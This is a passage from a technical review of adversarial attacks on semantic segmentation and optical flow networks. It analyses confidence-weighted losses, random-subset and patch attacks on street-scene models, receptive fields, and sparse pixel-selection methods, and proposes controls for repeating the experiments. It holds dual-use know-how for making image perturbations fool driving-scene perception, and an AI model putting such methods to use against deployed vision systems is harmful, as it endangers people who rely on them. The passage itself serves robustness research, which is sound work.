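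The shares matter because I-FGSM uses only the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose that raising one colour value lowers the road score at C and raises it equally at A and B. For each unit of change in the scores, the plain loss then rises by 0.98 at C and falls by 0.10 at A and 0.55 at B. The sum is +0.33, so the attack raises the colour value, which makes C more wrong but pushes A and B towards the correct label. The sum is −0.65 with the confidence-masked loss and about −0.20 with the entropy weights, so in both cases the attack lowers the value instead.

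If the attack dropped every misclassified pixel from the loss, including B, it would no longer work to keep those pixels misclassified. Later steps would still change their scores as a side effect of attacking neighbouring pixels. Maag and Fischer set the 75% threshold because these changes could return an uncertain pixel to its correct class.

At B, pavement's raw score exceeds road's by log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.1, so a slight shift restores the correct label. If a wrong class has at least 75% confidence, the true class has at most 25%, and the wrong class leads by at least log 3, or about 1.1. A side effect would have to be roughly ten times as large to undo the error. If the confidence falls below 75% anyway, the pixel counts again from the next step on. A label stays correct only if it flips back in the last step, and a tester can avoid this setback by keeping the most damaging image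 from the whole run. Maag and Fischer report no results for other thresholds.

### What the weighting adds to full-image attacks

In full-image attacks on both Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, the confidence-masked loss generally did better than the entropy-weighted one. Combining the two gave no further gain. Maag and Fischer explain that entropy weighting only reduces the influence of confidently wrong pixels, while the confidence mask removes it.

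The weighting helped most with PGD, raising APSR by up to 62.5 percentage points. Much of this gain comes from the weak performance of plain PGD. On Cityscapes, plain PGD often gave every pixel in an image the same wrong class, but when it didn't, it mislabelled only a few pixels. With the confidence-masked loss, the attack mislabelled almost every image. These PGD tests used ε = 1 and 40 steps of 1/30, whereas the subset attack uses I-FGSM with ε of 16 or 32. The settings are so different that the 62.5-point gain doesn't show how much the weighting helps on a random subset.

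Single-step FGSM also improved, which is more surprising because it computes the loss only once, on the clean image, where the confidence mask can remove only the network's ordinary mistakes. A rough calculation suggests why removing those mistakes could be enough. If 5% of the pixels are misclassified with an average pull of 0.9, and 95% are classified correctly with an average pull of 0.02, the misclassified pixels supply 70% of the total pull.

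A second comparison used weights from another attack, which estimates for each pixel how large a change the network can certainly withstand and concentrates on pixels with low estimates. Maag and Fischer put their loss into that attack's code and ran it against PSPNet on Pascal VOC. When each colour value could change by at most 0.004 (about one level out of 255 if colours run from 0 to 1), APSR rose from 82.5% to 99.7%. With a Euclidean limit of 1, it rose from 59.9% to 86.5%. The whole attack took about 1.4 times as long with its original weights.

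The weighting itself costs little. On DeepLabv3+ and Cityscapes, it raised the time for I-FGSM at ε = 16 from 3.01 to 3.07 seconds per image. The benchmark for strength was ALMA prox, the attack by Rony and colleagues, which reached an APSR of over 99% without any weighting. Maag and Fischer found that weighted I-FGSM at ε = 16 did about as much damage in 3 to 5% of the time:

| Network and dataset | Weighted I-FGSM, ε = 16 | Weighted PGD | ALMA prox, original loss |
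|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 3.07 s | 61.72 s | 64.75 s |
| BiSeNet, Cityscapes | 0.56 s | 10.05 s | 16.81 s |
| DeepLabv3+, Pascal VOC | 1.43 s | 28.16 s | 30.76 s |
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 1.30 s | 26.96 s | 29.91 s |

I-FGSM is faster partly because it has an easier task. It could change each colour value by up to 16 levels, whereas ALMA prox searches for the smallest change that ruins the label map. PGD took twice as many steps as I-FGSM but about 20 times as long, so differences between the programs probably account for much of that gap. The table is useful for planning a test, but it doesn't reliably rank the algorithms.

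### The experiment on a random subset

Maag and Fischer ran the subset attack on Cityscapes images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, against two real-time networks, BiSeNet and DDRNet. On clean images, BiSeNet had an mIoU of 74.4% and DDRNet 77.8%. They compared their attack with the patch attack by Nesti and colleagues, run with its default settings, and had their attack alter exactly as many pixels as the patch covered. They used the confidence-masked version of the loss, which had done best on full images.

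The subset attack did more damage than the patch, as measured by APSR, once ε reached 16 on DDRNet and 32 on BiSeNet. The text gives only these thresholds, and the APSR values appear in a chart.

The attack was clearly weaker when it altered only a random subset of pixels than when it altered every pixel. On full images, weighted I-FGSM at ε = 16 came close to ALMA prox, which had an APSR of over 99%. At the same ε on a random subset, it damaged BiSeNet less than a patch did.

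The two thresholds don't show that DDRNet is more vulnerable to scattered pixels, because the patch may have been less effective against it. In tests by Nesti and colleagues with patches trained for varying positions, DDRNet lost 13 to 33 points of mIoU, depending on patch size, and BiSeNet lost 24 to 50. A smaller ε might be enough to exceed the effect of a weaker patch, even if both networks responded equally to scattered changes.

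The attack also ran for 16 more steps at ε = 32 than at ε = 16, which may partly explain its success on BiSeNet at the larger threshold. Running it for 36 steps at ε = 16 would separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the larger ε.

The pixel fraction p is harder to reconstruct, because Maag and Fischer don't give the size of the patch. Nesti and colleagues tested three sizes on full-size Cityscapes images. If the patch shrank along with the image, p is the same as at full size. If the patch kept its dimensions in pixels, it covered four times the share:

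| Patch size | Pixels | Share of a 2048 × 1024 image | Share of a 1024 × 512 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 150 | 45,000 | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| 400 × 200 | 80,000 | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| 600 × 300 | 180,000 | 8.6% | 34.3% |

The highest figure is unlikely, since Maag and Fischer describe attacking "only a few pixels". Even without it, p could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, a sevenfold range. By the linear rule for budgets, ε = 32 would then correspond to a full-image magnitude between 0.7 and 4.9. The attack would be remarkably efficient at 0.7 but much less so at 4.9. Maag and Fischer have released their code, which may show the patch size and how the program draws the pixels.

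### Entire image or big parts of it

Maag and Fischer claim in their introduction that the subset attack causes wrong predictions for "the entire image". In their conclusion, they write more carefully of "big parts of the image", which fits the experiment better.

One reason is that the subset attack mostly changed labels in the lower part of the image, while the patch mostly affected the upper part. Maag and Fischer saw this in their example and say that it holds more generally. In a street scene, the lower part is largely road, pavement and vehicles. A uniform random draw spreads the altered pixels evenly over the image, so their positions alone can't explain why the errors are concentrated at the bottom.

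The smallest patch that Nesti and colleagues trained for varying positions lowered BiSeNet's mIoU from 69% on clean images to 45%. An attack could do more damage than that patch and still leave a large part of the street scene correctly labelled.

An average APSR can also hide large differences between images. Plain PGD on Cityscapes either ruined an image or barely affected it, so an average of 50% could mean that the attack ruined half the images and barely affected the rest. To support a claim about entire images, a tester would have to report how the APSR varies across images, for instance by giving the share of images in which at least 90% of the labels were wrong. Maag and Fischer give no such figure for the subset attack.

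### Controls for a repeat

The most important missing control is unoptimised noise on the same pixels. A segmentation network may mislabel parts of an image simply because thousands of scattered pixels have changed colour, whatever the new colours are. Nesti and colleagues ran this control for patches. On BiSeNet, their largest patch reduced the mIoU from 69% to 54% with random colours, and to 19% when optimised for varying positions. About 15 of the 50 points lost therefore required no optimisation. For a random-subset attack, the equivalent control keeps the mask and moves each colour value up or down by ε at random. The difference between the attack's APSR and the control's measures how much the optimisation adds.

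A repeat should also run the same pixel masks with the plain loss L, to show how much of the subset result comes from the confidence mask. The confidence mask could help less than it does on full images, because a weak attack leaves most labels correct, so few pixels become confidently wrong and the mask has little to remove. It could also help more, because each altered colour value has to change more labels and conflicts between them are more common.

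Maag and Fischer kept the number of altered pixels fixed, so their experiment can't show how few are enough. A tester could try 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the pixels at the same ε and number of steps. Reporting APSR separately for altered and unaltered pixels would help. If the mask covers 8.6% of the image, the altered pixels alone can contribute up to 8.6 percentage points to APSR, so the figure for unaltered pixels is needed to see how far the damage spreads.

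Maag and Fischer also don't report how much the result varies between random draws of pixels, or say whether each image had its own mask. A comparison should use the same mask for every loss and every ε, so that a lucky draw can't favour one of them. Repeating the comparison with about ten masks per image would show how much the results vary.

The attack probably also needs more steps. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* found that testing these networks requires many iterations, and that some networks earlier work had called robust were not robust at all. Those tests used full-image attacks, but Kurakin and colleagues' rule leaves few spare steps on a subset too. A tester can keep doubling the number of steps until APSR stops rising, and should use the same number for every ε.

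These controls take little time on a fast network. At 0.56 seconds per image, running ten masks for each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images takes about 47 minutes on Maag and Fischer's hardware. Running a single mask per image with 200 steps instead of 20 would take about 35 minutes. On DeepLabv3+, where each step takes roughly seven times as long, a tester may prefer to run the full set of controls on a random sample of the images.

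## Why altered pixels change labels elsewhere in the image

If an attacker alters 5% of the pixels and most of the label map comes out wrong, nearly all the wrong labels belong to pixels whose colours haven't changed. This is possible because a segmentation network predicts each label from an area of the image around the pixel. A changed pixel can affect labels out to a distance that depends on the network's design. The distance needed to affect the unaltered pixels depends on where the altered ones are.

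### How influence spreads from layer to layer

A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window of its input, often 3 by 3. After one such layer, a changed pixel has affected its own position and its eight neighbours, and each further layer carries the change one position further. For n layers with windows k pixels wide, the receptive field of an output pixel is

width = 1 + n · (k − 1)

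so 40 layers with 3 by 3 windows give a field 81 pixels wide.

Subsampling widens the field much faster. A layer that keeps only every second value in each direction doubles the distance that every later layer covers. After four such layers, adjacent positions in the feature map are 16 image pixels apart, so the next 3 by 3 layer widens the field by 32 pixels. Dilation also widens the field faster, by leaving gaps between the inputs in a window. Three 3 by 3 layers with spacings of 1, 2 and 4 have a field 15 pixels wide, compared with 7 without gaps.

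These widths describe the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel with any influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that most of this influence comes from pixels near the middle, because they have many more paths through the layers to the output than pixels at the edge. For example, if each layer adds up three neighbouring values in a single row of pixels, the five pixels in the field have weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 after two layers. After three layers, the weights are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, and with more layers they approach a bell curve.

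The effective receptive field is the part of the theoretical field where a pixel's influence is more than negligible. With equal weights, the bell curve of influence after n layers of k by k windows has a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). For 3 by 3 windows, this is 2.6 pixels after 10 layers and 5.2 after 40. Between 10 and 40 layers, the theoretical field grows almost fourfold, from 21 pixels wide to 81, while the effective field only doubles.

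The proof covers simplified networks without non-linear steps, but Luo and colleagues found nearly the same shape in networks that had them. They also found that subsampling and dilation enlarge the effective field considerably, while skip connections, which let values bypass layers, shrink it.

A segmentation network trained on CamVid, a collection of urban street scenes, had a theoretical receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its measured effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, when it covered about 7% of the theoretical area.

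A tester can measure the effective receptive field of any network with one backward pass, by setting the gradient to 1 at one output position and 0 everywhere else, then measuring the size of the resulting gradient at each input pixel. The result depends on the image, so it makes sense to average over several. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to single pixels, but an attacker changes thousands of pixels together, often by large amounts, and many weak influences can add up. The effective receptive field is therefore a good guide to typical distances, but not a hard limit on what an attack can reach.

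### Modules that carry information across the whole image

A small receptive field makes segmentation harder, because a grey area may be road, wall or sky depending on what surrounds it. Many newer networks therefore have a context module, which brings in information from much further away in the image.

The simplest kind is global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions and makes the result available everywhere. *BiSeNet* (2018) describes a network of the same name with a "context path", a lightweight subnetwork that ends in global average pooling. BiSeNet combines the pooled result with the path's other features. It also uses global averages in its attention refinement modules, which adjust the features at each stage. Every pixel can therefore affect every label.

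At the end of its low-resolution branch, DDRNet has a comparable module that pools over windows of several sizes, up to the whole image. PSPNet pools its last feature map at four scales and appends the results to that map before predicting the classes.

Attention modules also combine features from distant positions, but the weights depend on the content of the image. PSANet learns connections between each position and all the others. DANet replaces the features at each position with a weighted sum over all positions. SegFormer, a transformer, uses attention throughout its encoder, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first stage.

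If a network averages over 512 positions, each position has a fixed weight of 1/512, so an attacker can gain influence only by producing unusually large feature values. With attention, the attacker may also be able to increase the weights of the altered positions. Attention modules should therefore be more vulnerable to a small patch, but the measurements below only partly support this.

Maag and Fischer's subset experiment used two networks, BiSeNet and DDRNet. Both pool over the whole image, so the experiment can't show whether the attack needs that pooling.

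### How far the influence has to travel

At p = 5%, the attacker can alter 26,214 pixels of a 1024 by 512 image. If these are scattered at random, the average distance from a pixel to the nearest altered one is roughly

distance ≈ 1 / (2√p)

or about 2.2 pixels. A window of 11 by 11 pixels contains six altered pixels on average, and only about one window in 500 contains none.

A square patch of the same area is 162 pixels wide. If it sits in the centre, its nearest point is about 465 pixels from each corner of the image. The average distance to the patch over the whole image is about 207 pixels, more than 90 times the average distance for scattered pixels.

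The table gives the same calculation for other pixel fractions. The fourth column uses a radius of 75 pixels, half the width that Luo and colleagues measured after training. It applies to labels away from the image's edges.

| p | Altered pixels | Scattered: average distance to the nearest | Scattered: altered pixels within 75 pixels of a label | Centred patch: distance to image corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
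| 10% | 52,429 | 1.5 | 1,767 | 422 |
| 5% | 26,214 | 2.2 | 884 | 465 |
| 1% | 5,243 | 5.0 | 177 | 524 |
| 0.1% | 524 | 15.8 | 18 | 557 |

Even at p = 0.1%, nearly every label has randomly chosen altered pixels within its effective field. With a centred patch at p = 5%, only about 18% of the image lies in the patch or within 75 pixels of it. Given the theoretical field of 505 pixels, the patch could affect about 65% of the image, but its influence on most of that area would be very weak.

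Judging from these distances, scattered pixels could corrupt a whole label map through short-range influence alone. A patch can do so only if the network carries its influence over hundreds of pixels. People who say that an attack "spreads" over the image may mean either that altered pixels all over the image each affect their surroundings, or that the network carries the effect of pixels altered in one place to the rest of the image.

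Being close to every label doesn't guarantee success, because the conflicts between labels that Metzen and colleagues described remain.

A context module matters for scattered pixels as well as for patches. If each position in a coarse feature map summarises 32 by 32 image pixels, then at p = 5% an attack can alter about 51 of those 1,024 pixels. A scattered attack can therefore shift the features a little at every position, which also shifts the global average. Because scattered pixels can change labels through both the local features and the global average, a successful attack on BiSeNet doesn't show which route was responsible.

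### Attacks from a distance

Nakka and Salzmann tested long-range influence directly, using the non-overlapping perturbation and fooling masks described in the first section. They altered only static parts of Cityscapes scenes, such as road, buildings and sky, and tried to make vehicles and people disappear. They aimed to give each pixel of a moving object the label of the nearest background class and keep all other labels the same. They used 150 images in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area.

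The attack ran PGD for up to 100 steps and stopped once 90% of the target pixels had the intended label, so 90% is the highest possible score. As in Metzen and colleagues' attack, the loss excluded pixels that already had the intended label, in this case with at least 30% confidence.

When the attacker could alter all static pixels by up to about 2.5 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 29% of the target pixels in an FCN, a plain convolutional network, and on 85% in PSPNet and PSANet. Nakka and Salzmann then raised the limit to half the colour range and kept the altered pixels at least a given distance from any moving object. The next table shows the share of target pixels that took the intended label. The figures for U-Net, which combines a contracting and an expanding path, come from Nakka and Salzmann's preprint.

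| Network | mIoU on clean images | No minimum distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN (dilated convolutions) | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |
| U-Net | 34% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 47% |

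The attack's effect on the FCN collapses at a distance of 50 pixels, which fits the small effective receptive fields that Luo and colleagues found. The context modules of PSPNet and PSANet let an attack change labels much further away.

Distance itself has a smaller effect than these figures indicate, because a larger minimum distance also leaves fewer pixels to alter. For the FCN, the Euclidean size of the perturbation fell by about half as the minimum distance rose from 50 to 150 pixels, while the largest change to any colour value stayed the same. That suggests the attacker altered about a quarter as many pixels at the larger distance.

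### Searching for the best places to alter

In a second experiment, Nakka and Salzmann let the attacker search for the most effective locations. They divided the static area into blocks, each with its own mask Mₜ, and minimised

J(δ) + λ₁ · ‖δ‖₂² + λ₂ · Σₜ ‖Mₜ ⊙ δ‖₂

J is the attack's loss, which is low when the target pixels have the intended labels and the others keep theirs. The second term penalises large changes. The last term is the sum of the unsquared lengths of the changes in each block. Squaring the lengths would leave small changes in every block, because tiny changes would add almost nothing to the penalty. Without squaring, even a small change adds a meaningful penalty, so a block stays unaltered unless changing it lowers J enough to outweigh the added penalty.

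Nakka and Salzmann first ran the attack with a large λ₂. They then kept only the blocks with the largest changes and ran the attack again on those, with λ₂ set to zero. On Cityscapes, the blocks measured 120 by 60 pixels.

In the strictest setting, the attacker could alter 5% of the static area, which is at most 4.6% of the image, or about three full blocks. The attack still succeeded on 44% of the target pixels in PSANet and 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, but on only 1% in the FCN. When the attacker could alter a quarter of the static area, the rates were 78%, 70%, 64% and 12% for PSANet, PSPNet, DANet and the FCN respectively.

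The difference was smaller on Pascal VOC, where the strictest setting gave 69% for PSANet and 12% for the FCN. PSANet's rate there peaked at 80% when the attacker could alter 10% of the background, and fell to 68% when the attacker could alter 25%. The larger area included the smaller one, so the drop must come from the optimisation, perhaps because the attack also penalised the size of the changes.

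### A patch in the centre

The third experiment is the closest to an ordinary patch attack. Nakka and Salzmann placed a rectangle in the centre of the image and trained one pattern to work on all images, using 100 Cityscapes validation images for training and the other 400 for testing. Colour values in the patch could change by up to 30% of the range, or about 77 levels. The table shows the share of all labels that differed from the network's prediction on the clean image, again with U-Net from the preprint.

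| Network | Patch covers 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DRN | 3% | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| U-Net | 26% | 58% | 76% | 90% |

At every patch size, the share of labels that changed in the FCN is about twice the share of the image that the patch covers, which suggests that the damage did not spread far beyond the patch. About a quarter of the image lies in the largest patch or within 75 pixels of it. The share of changed labels is much higher than that in PSPNet (83%) and PSANet (90%), so most of their errors must have come from long-range influence.

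Nakka and Salzmann write that context makes networks more vulnerable even when the attacker alters less than 1% of the image. The smallest patch in their Cityscapes table has 5,202 pixels, or 0.99% of the image, and it did much damage only to PSANet and U-Net. It changed 3% of PSPNet's labels, hardly more than the FCN's. On Pascal VOC, a patch covering the same share of the image changed 4% of PSANet's labels and 6% of the FCN's. PSANet did clearly worse than the FCN there only once the patch covered 4% of the image, which changed 28% of PSANet's labels and 10% of the FCN's. In their conclusion, Nakka and Salzmann write that altering 2.3% of the image is enough to attack PSANet and PSPNet, which fits the Cityscapes results better than the claim of less than 1%.

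DANet uses attention, yet the smallest patch changed only 4% of its labels, so attention alone may not make a network vulnerable. The design of the attention module seems to matter, and perhaps also how the network was trained.

### Context or accuracy?

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to attacks from a distance. The best evidence is the comparison between the FCN, PSPNet and PSANet, which all use a ResNet-50 feature extractor. PSPNet and PSANet also have context modules, and they are more accurate than the FCN and far more sensitive to these attacks.

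Wide context explains the results for the other networks better than accuracy alone does. DANet is only one point more accurate than the FCN, but much easier to attack from 50 pixels away. DRN is slightly less accurate than the FCN and still more exposed. U-Net, which gets wide context from its contracting path, is by far the least accurate network but about as exposed as PSANet. The U-Net result may be unreliable, since Nakka and Salzmann trained that network themselves and its mIoU of 34% suggests that the training went badly. DANet and DRN also use different feature extractors from the other three networks, which may affect the comparison.

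The most useful result for random-subset attacks comes from full-image attacks that Nakka and Salzmann ran to test a method for detecting attacks. These attacks were meant to ruin the whole label map, and they mislabelled 90% of the pixels in the FCN, 83% in PSPNet, 92% in PSANet and 82% in DANet. The FCN was almost immune to changes 50 pixels away, but it did no better than the other networks when the changes covered the whole image.

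This supports the inference about short-range influence. However, the FCN needed somewhat larger changes, up to 10% of the colour range compared with 5 or 6% in the other networks, so context probably still helped the attacker. These attacks also altered every pixel, so it remains unclear whether altering 5% of the pixels would be enough for the FCN.

### Patch attacks on optical flow

Optical flow is another task in which a network makes a prediction for every pixel. The network receives two consecutive video frames and estimates how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. The usual measure of accuracy is the end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true ends of this movement.

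*Attacking Optical Flow* (Ranjan, Janai and colleagues, 2019) trained circular patches to reverse the direction of the estimated movement and pasted them into street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. On FlowNetC, a patch covering 0.1% of the image raised the error from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and one covering 4.8% raised it to 95.3. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% of the image affected the estimates in about half the image.

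Most of this damage was outside the patch. With a patch trained to work on several networks, FlowNetC's error was 86.1 pixels over the whole image and 80.7 pixels when Ranjan and colleagues excluded the patch area.

Ranjan and colleagues blamed the encoder-decoder design, in which a network shrinks the image to a coarse feature map and then enlarges it again. An adversarial patch badly disrupted FlowNetC and FlowNet2, which have this design. It hardly affected networks with a spatial pyramid, which estimate movement on a small version of the image and then refine it. To trace the patch's effect inside the networks, the researchers used the same noise image for both frames, with the patch pasted in. Nothing moves between identical frames, so every estimated movement is an error. In FlowNetC, the patch's effect covered the entire feature map by the end of the encoder, and the decoder then amplified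 it.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) disagreed about the cause. Their evidence came from FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder network without FlowNetC's correlation layer, which compares small areas of the two frames to find matches. A patch of 102 by 102 pixels in the worst position raised FlowNetC's error from 11.5 to 52.7, but FlowNetS's only from 14.3 to 17.4.

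They also corrected a mistake in the earlier tests, which had scaled the input colours differently from the training data for FlowNetC and FlowNet2. With the right scaling, the largest patch raised FlowNet2's error to 13.4 instead of 43.1. FlowNetC remained vulnerable, but FlowNet2's result was no longer strong evidence against encoder-decoders. The same mistake could easily exaggerate an attack's effect in a segmentation test.

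To locate the fault in FlowNetC, Schrodi and colleagues ran the network with a patch of plain noise and saved its internal values. Then they ran it with the adversarial patch and replaced one part's output with the saved values. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error from 26.0 to 12.7. Replacing the output of a connection that bypasses this layer left the attack fully effective.

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the errors to repeated patterns in the patches, which match each other in many places. FlowNetC compares areas only 31 pixels wide, so an area may contain nothing but the pattern, and later layers spread the false matches to the surroundings. To test this, they used a hand-drawn patch of black and white stripes, with no optimisation. At 102 by 102 pixels, it raised FlowNetC's worst-case error to 46.1. When they retrained the network with a receptive field of 103 pixels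 before the correlation layer, the same patch raised the error only to 13.1. They had also changed the training method, but in a series of variants, robustness increased with the size of the receptive field.

A larger receptive field thus protected these networks, whereas Nakka and Salzmann found that wider context made segmentation networks more vulnerable. Both results are plausible, because a wider field lets a distant patch influence a label but also brings in unaltered pixels that can outweigh the patch. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how the network uses the extra information, so the size of the field alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability.

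A wider receptive field should offer less protection against scattered pixels than against a patch. A window larger than the patch always contains some unaltered surroundings, and their share grows with the window. With scattered pixels at p = 5%, a window of any size contains about 5% altered pixels, so enlarging it does not dilute the attack. An 11 by 11 window contains about 6 altered pixels, give or take 2.4, and a 101 by 101 window contains about 510, give or take 22.

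PWC-Net, RAFT and the improved FlowNetC, three optical flow networks that resist patches, were still vulnerable to small changes across the whole image. Schrodi and colleagues could make networks output almost any movement they chose by changing colours by at most 0.02, or about five levels of 8-bit colour if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Resistance to a patch is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a random-subset attack.

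### Separating the two mechanisms

A tester can find out which mechanism a random-subset attack uses by confining the altered pixels to one half of the image. Nakka and Salzmann's distance test is a close relative, but it altered every permitted pixel instead of a random subset, and the number of pixels changed with the distance. The following design avoids both problems:

1. Draw 5% of the pixels in the left half of a 1024 by 512 image, which gives 13,107 alterable pixels, and leave the right half unchanged.
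2. Run the attack twice with the same mask, once with a loss over the whole label map and once with a loss over the right half only.
3. Count the labels in the right half that differ from the prediction on the clean image, in vertical strips at increasing distances from the middle line.
4. Repeat the test with a square patch of the same area, with sides of about 114 pixels, in the left half.

If altered pixels mainly affect nearby labels, errors in the right half should fall to almost zero within about one effective receptive field radius of the boundary between the halves. For a radius of 75 pixels, that strip covers about 15% of the right half. If errors are still frequent 200 or 400 pixels from the boundary, the network is carrying the influence across the image.

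Under the whole-map loss, the attack may change few labels in the right half because easier targets are available on the left. A low error rate on the right could therefore occur even if the altered pixels can influence labels there. The right-half loss leaves the attacker no other targets, so its result shows how far that influence can reach.

This test shows whether long-range influence is possible, but an attack with pixels all over the image may not depend on it. Schrodi and colleagues' feature swap can help check whether it does. On BiSeNet, the tester would save the globally pooled features from a run with unoptimised noise on the same random pixels, then insert them while the network processes the attacked image. If most of the errors disappear, the attack relied on the pooled features, whereas if most remain, it works mainly through local features.

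Even then, the attack may have used the pooled features only because they were available. To check, the tester should rerun the attack with the saved features held fixed from the start, so that altered pixels can change labels only through short-range influence. If APSR recovers, that influence is enough on its own.

A simpler comparison, which needs no changes inside the network, is to attack the FCN and PSANet with the same masks, ε and number of steps. The two share the same feature extractor but differ greatly in long-range influence. Similar APSR values would suggest that context matters little for scattered pixels. A much lower value for the FCN would suggest that the attack needs a context module, or at least gains a lot from one. Adding a transformer such as SegFormer would be worthwhile, because PSANet and DANet apply attention only after a convolutional feature extractor, and their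 results may not carry over to a network that uses attention throughout.

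## Choosing the pixels instead of drawing them at random

An attacker who can choose the pixels still alters k = p · N of them, but searches for the perturbation mask whose k pixels together do the most damage. Most methods for this search come from work on image classifiers. Song and colleagues adapted several of them to segmentation and compared them with a new method, SegPAR.

### What a good choice could be worth

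In the linear case, the best choice is easy to find. Add up the sizes of the three colour gradients at each pixel:

Gᵢ = |gᵢ,red| + |gᵢ,green| + |gᵢ,blue|

Altering pixel i by at most ε can raise the loss by up to ε · Gᵢ, so the attacker ranks all pixels by G and takes the top k. Compared with a random draw, this multiplies the gain by

advantage = (average G over the top k pixels) / (average G over all pixels)

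If every pixel had the same G, choosing pixels would be no better than drawing them at random. If G followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the top 5% of pixels would average 4.0 times the overall mean, so choosing them would match drawing 20% at random. The top 1% would average 5.6 times the mean.

A tester can compute this ratio for a real network with one backward pass, preferably using the confidence-masked loss. The ratio only describes small changes and measures the loss rather than the number of wrong labels.

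### Why the search is hard

The effects of large pixel changes interact, so ranking pixels one by one can give a poor set. Suppose a label flips when its lead over the next class falls by 1.0, and three pixels can each lower it by 0.6. Altering one pixel leaves the label the same, altering two flips it, and altering the third wastes part of the budget. An attacker who tests single pixels and sees only labels would discard all three, while one who ranks them by gradient would probably alter all three.

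To be sure of finding the best set of pixels, the attacker would have to compare whole sets, and there are far too many. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224 by 224 image. The number of ways to choose 5% of the pixels in a 1024 by 512 image has about 45,000 digits. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) notes that finding the smallest number of changes that fools a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

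Gradient methods also work poorly because they move gradually from one permitted image to another. The average of two images that each alter one pixel may alter two pixels, which exceeds a limit of one. A common workaround is to limit the sum of all absolute changes instead, which tends to concentrate the changes on a few values. But these changes can be too large for a valid image. Modas and colleagues tried such an attack on an ImageNet classifier, and it fooled the network on almost every image by altering 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the colours to the range from 0 to 255, the success rate fell to 13%.

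Their own attack, SparseFool, approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface and changes one colour value at a time, starting with the most influential. If a value reaches its limit before the image reaches the boundary, the attack moves on to the next. SparseFool doesn't enforce a fixed k. When Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, limited SparseFool to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary classifier still got 17.5% of the images right, compared with none under Zhong and Liu's attack.

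### Learning positions with gradients

Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent to a strict ℓ0 budget. Their attack, PGD0, takes a gradient step on every pixel, clips the colours to the valid range and resets all but the k pixels with the largest changes to their original colours.

The reset makes it hard for new pixels to enter the set. A pixel already in the set keeps its accumulated change, say 100 levels, while a pixel outside starts from zero and would have to change by more than 100 levels in a single step to replace it. Zhong and Liu found that PGD0 often gets stuck with a poor set.

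Their alternative, sPGD, stores a colour change for every pixel, including those outside the current mask, and gives each pixel a score s. In the notation of the masked attack, x′ = x + M ⊙ δ, it updates both δ and M:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L))

s ← s + β · ∇ₛL / ‖∇ₛL‖₂

M = 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores, 0 elsewhere

Here α and β are step sizes, and clip keeps the colours valid. The difficulty is the gradient for the scores. A tiny change in s usually leaves the top k pixels the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu ignore the top-k selection when they compute this gradient and use the slope of a smooth function instead:

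gradient of sᵢ ≈ σ′(sᵢ) · Σ_c gᵢ,c · δᵢ,c

The sum runs over the three colour channels, and σ′, the slope of the sigmoid function, is always positive. A pixel's score therefore rises if its stored change would raise the loss and falls if the change would lower it. The same holds for pixels outside the mask, because one backward pass gives the gradient at every pixel.

One version of sPGD updates stored colours only inside the mask, which refines the pixels already selected. The other updates the colours of all pixels, so those outside the mask are better prepared if they are selected later. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, sPGD draws new random scores.

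Zhong and Liu measured how much each part contributes when tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, where again 20 pixels could be altered. Without an attack, the classifier classified 76.2% of the images correctly.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate updates for mask and colours | 58.0% |
| The same, with continuous scores | 33.9% |
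| The same, with new random scores when stuck | 18.1% |

A better search for positions thus made the attack much stronger with the same number of pixels. All four attacks searched for positions, though, so the table compares better searches with worse ones. It has no row for random positions with optimised colours.

sPGD can also respect a magnitude limit. In one test, Zhong and Liu let it place a fixed shape anywhere on an ImageNet photograph, with a limit on how far each colour could change. They combined it with a random search and counted an image as fooled if either attack succeeded. With a circle of 208 pixels and ε = 64, the classifier still got 8.8% of the images right. With a letter A of 1,747 pixels and ε = 8, it got 2.0% right. The product of pixels and magnitude is about the same in both cases, 13,312 and 13,976, so the similar results fit the ε · p rule reasonably well.

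### Random search

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack of the same name that doesn't use gradients. It starts with k pixels drawn uniformly at random and randomly sets each of their colour channels to its lowest or highest value. At each step, it swaps some of the altered pixels for new ones with random extreme colours. It keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake, and otherwise undoes it. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. The attacker needs the network's class scores, but not its weights.

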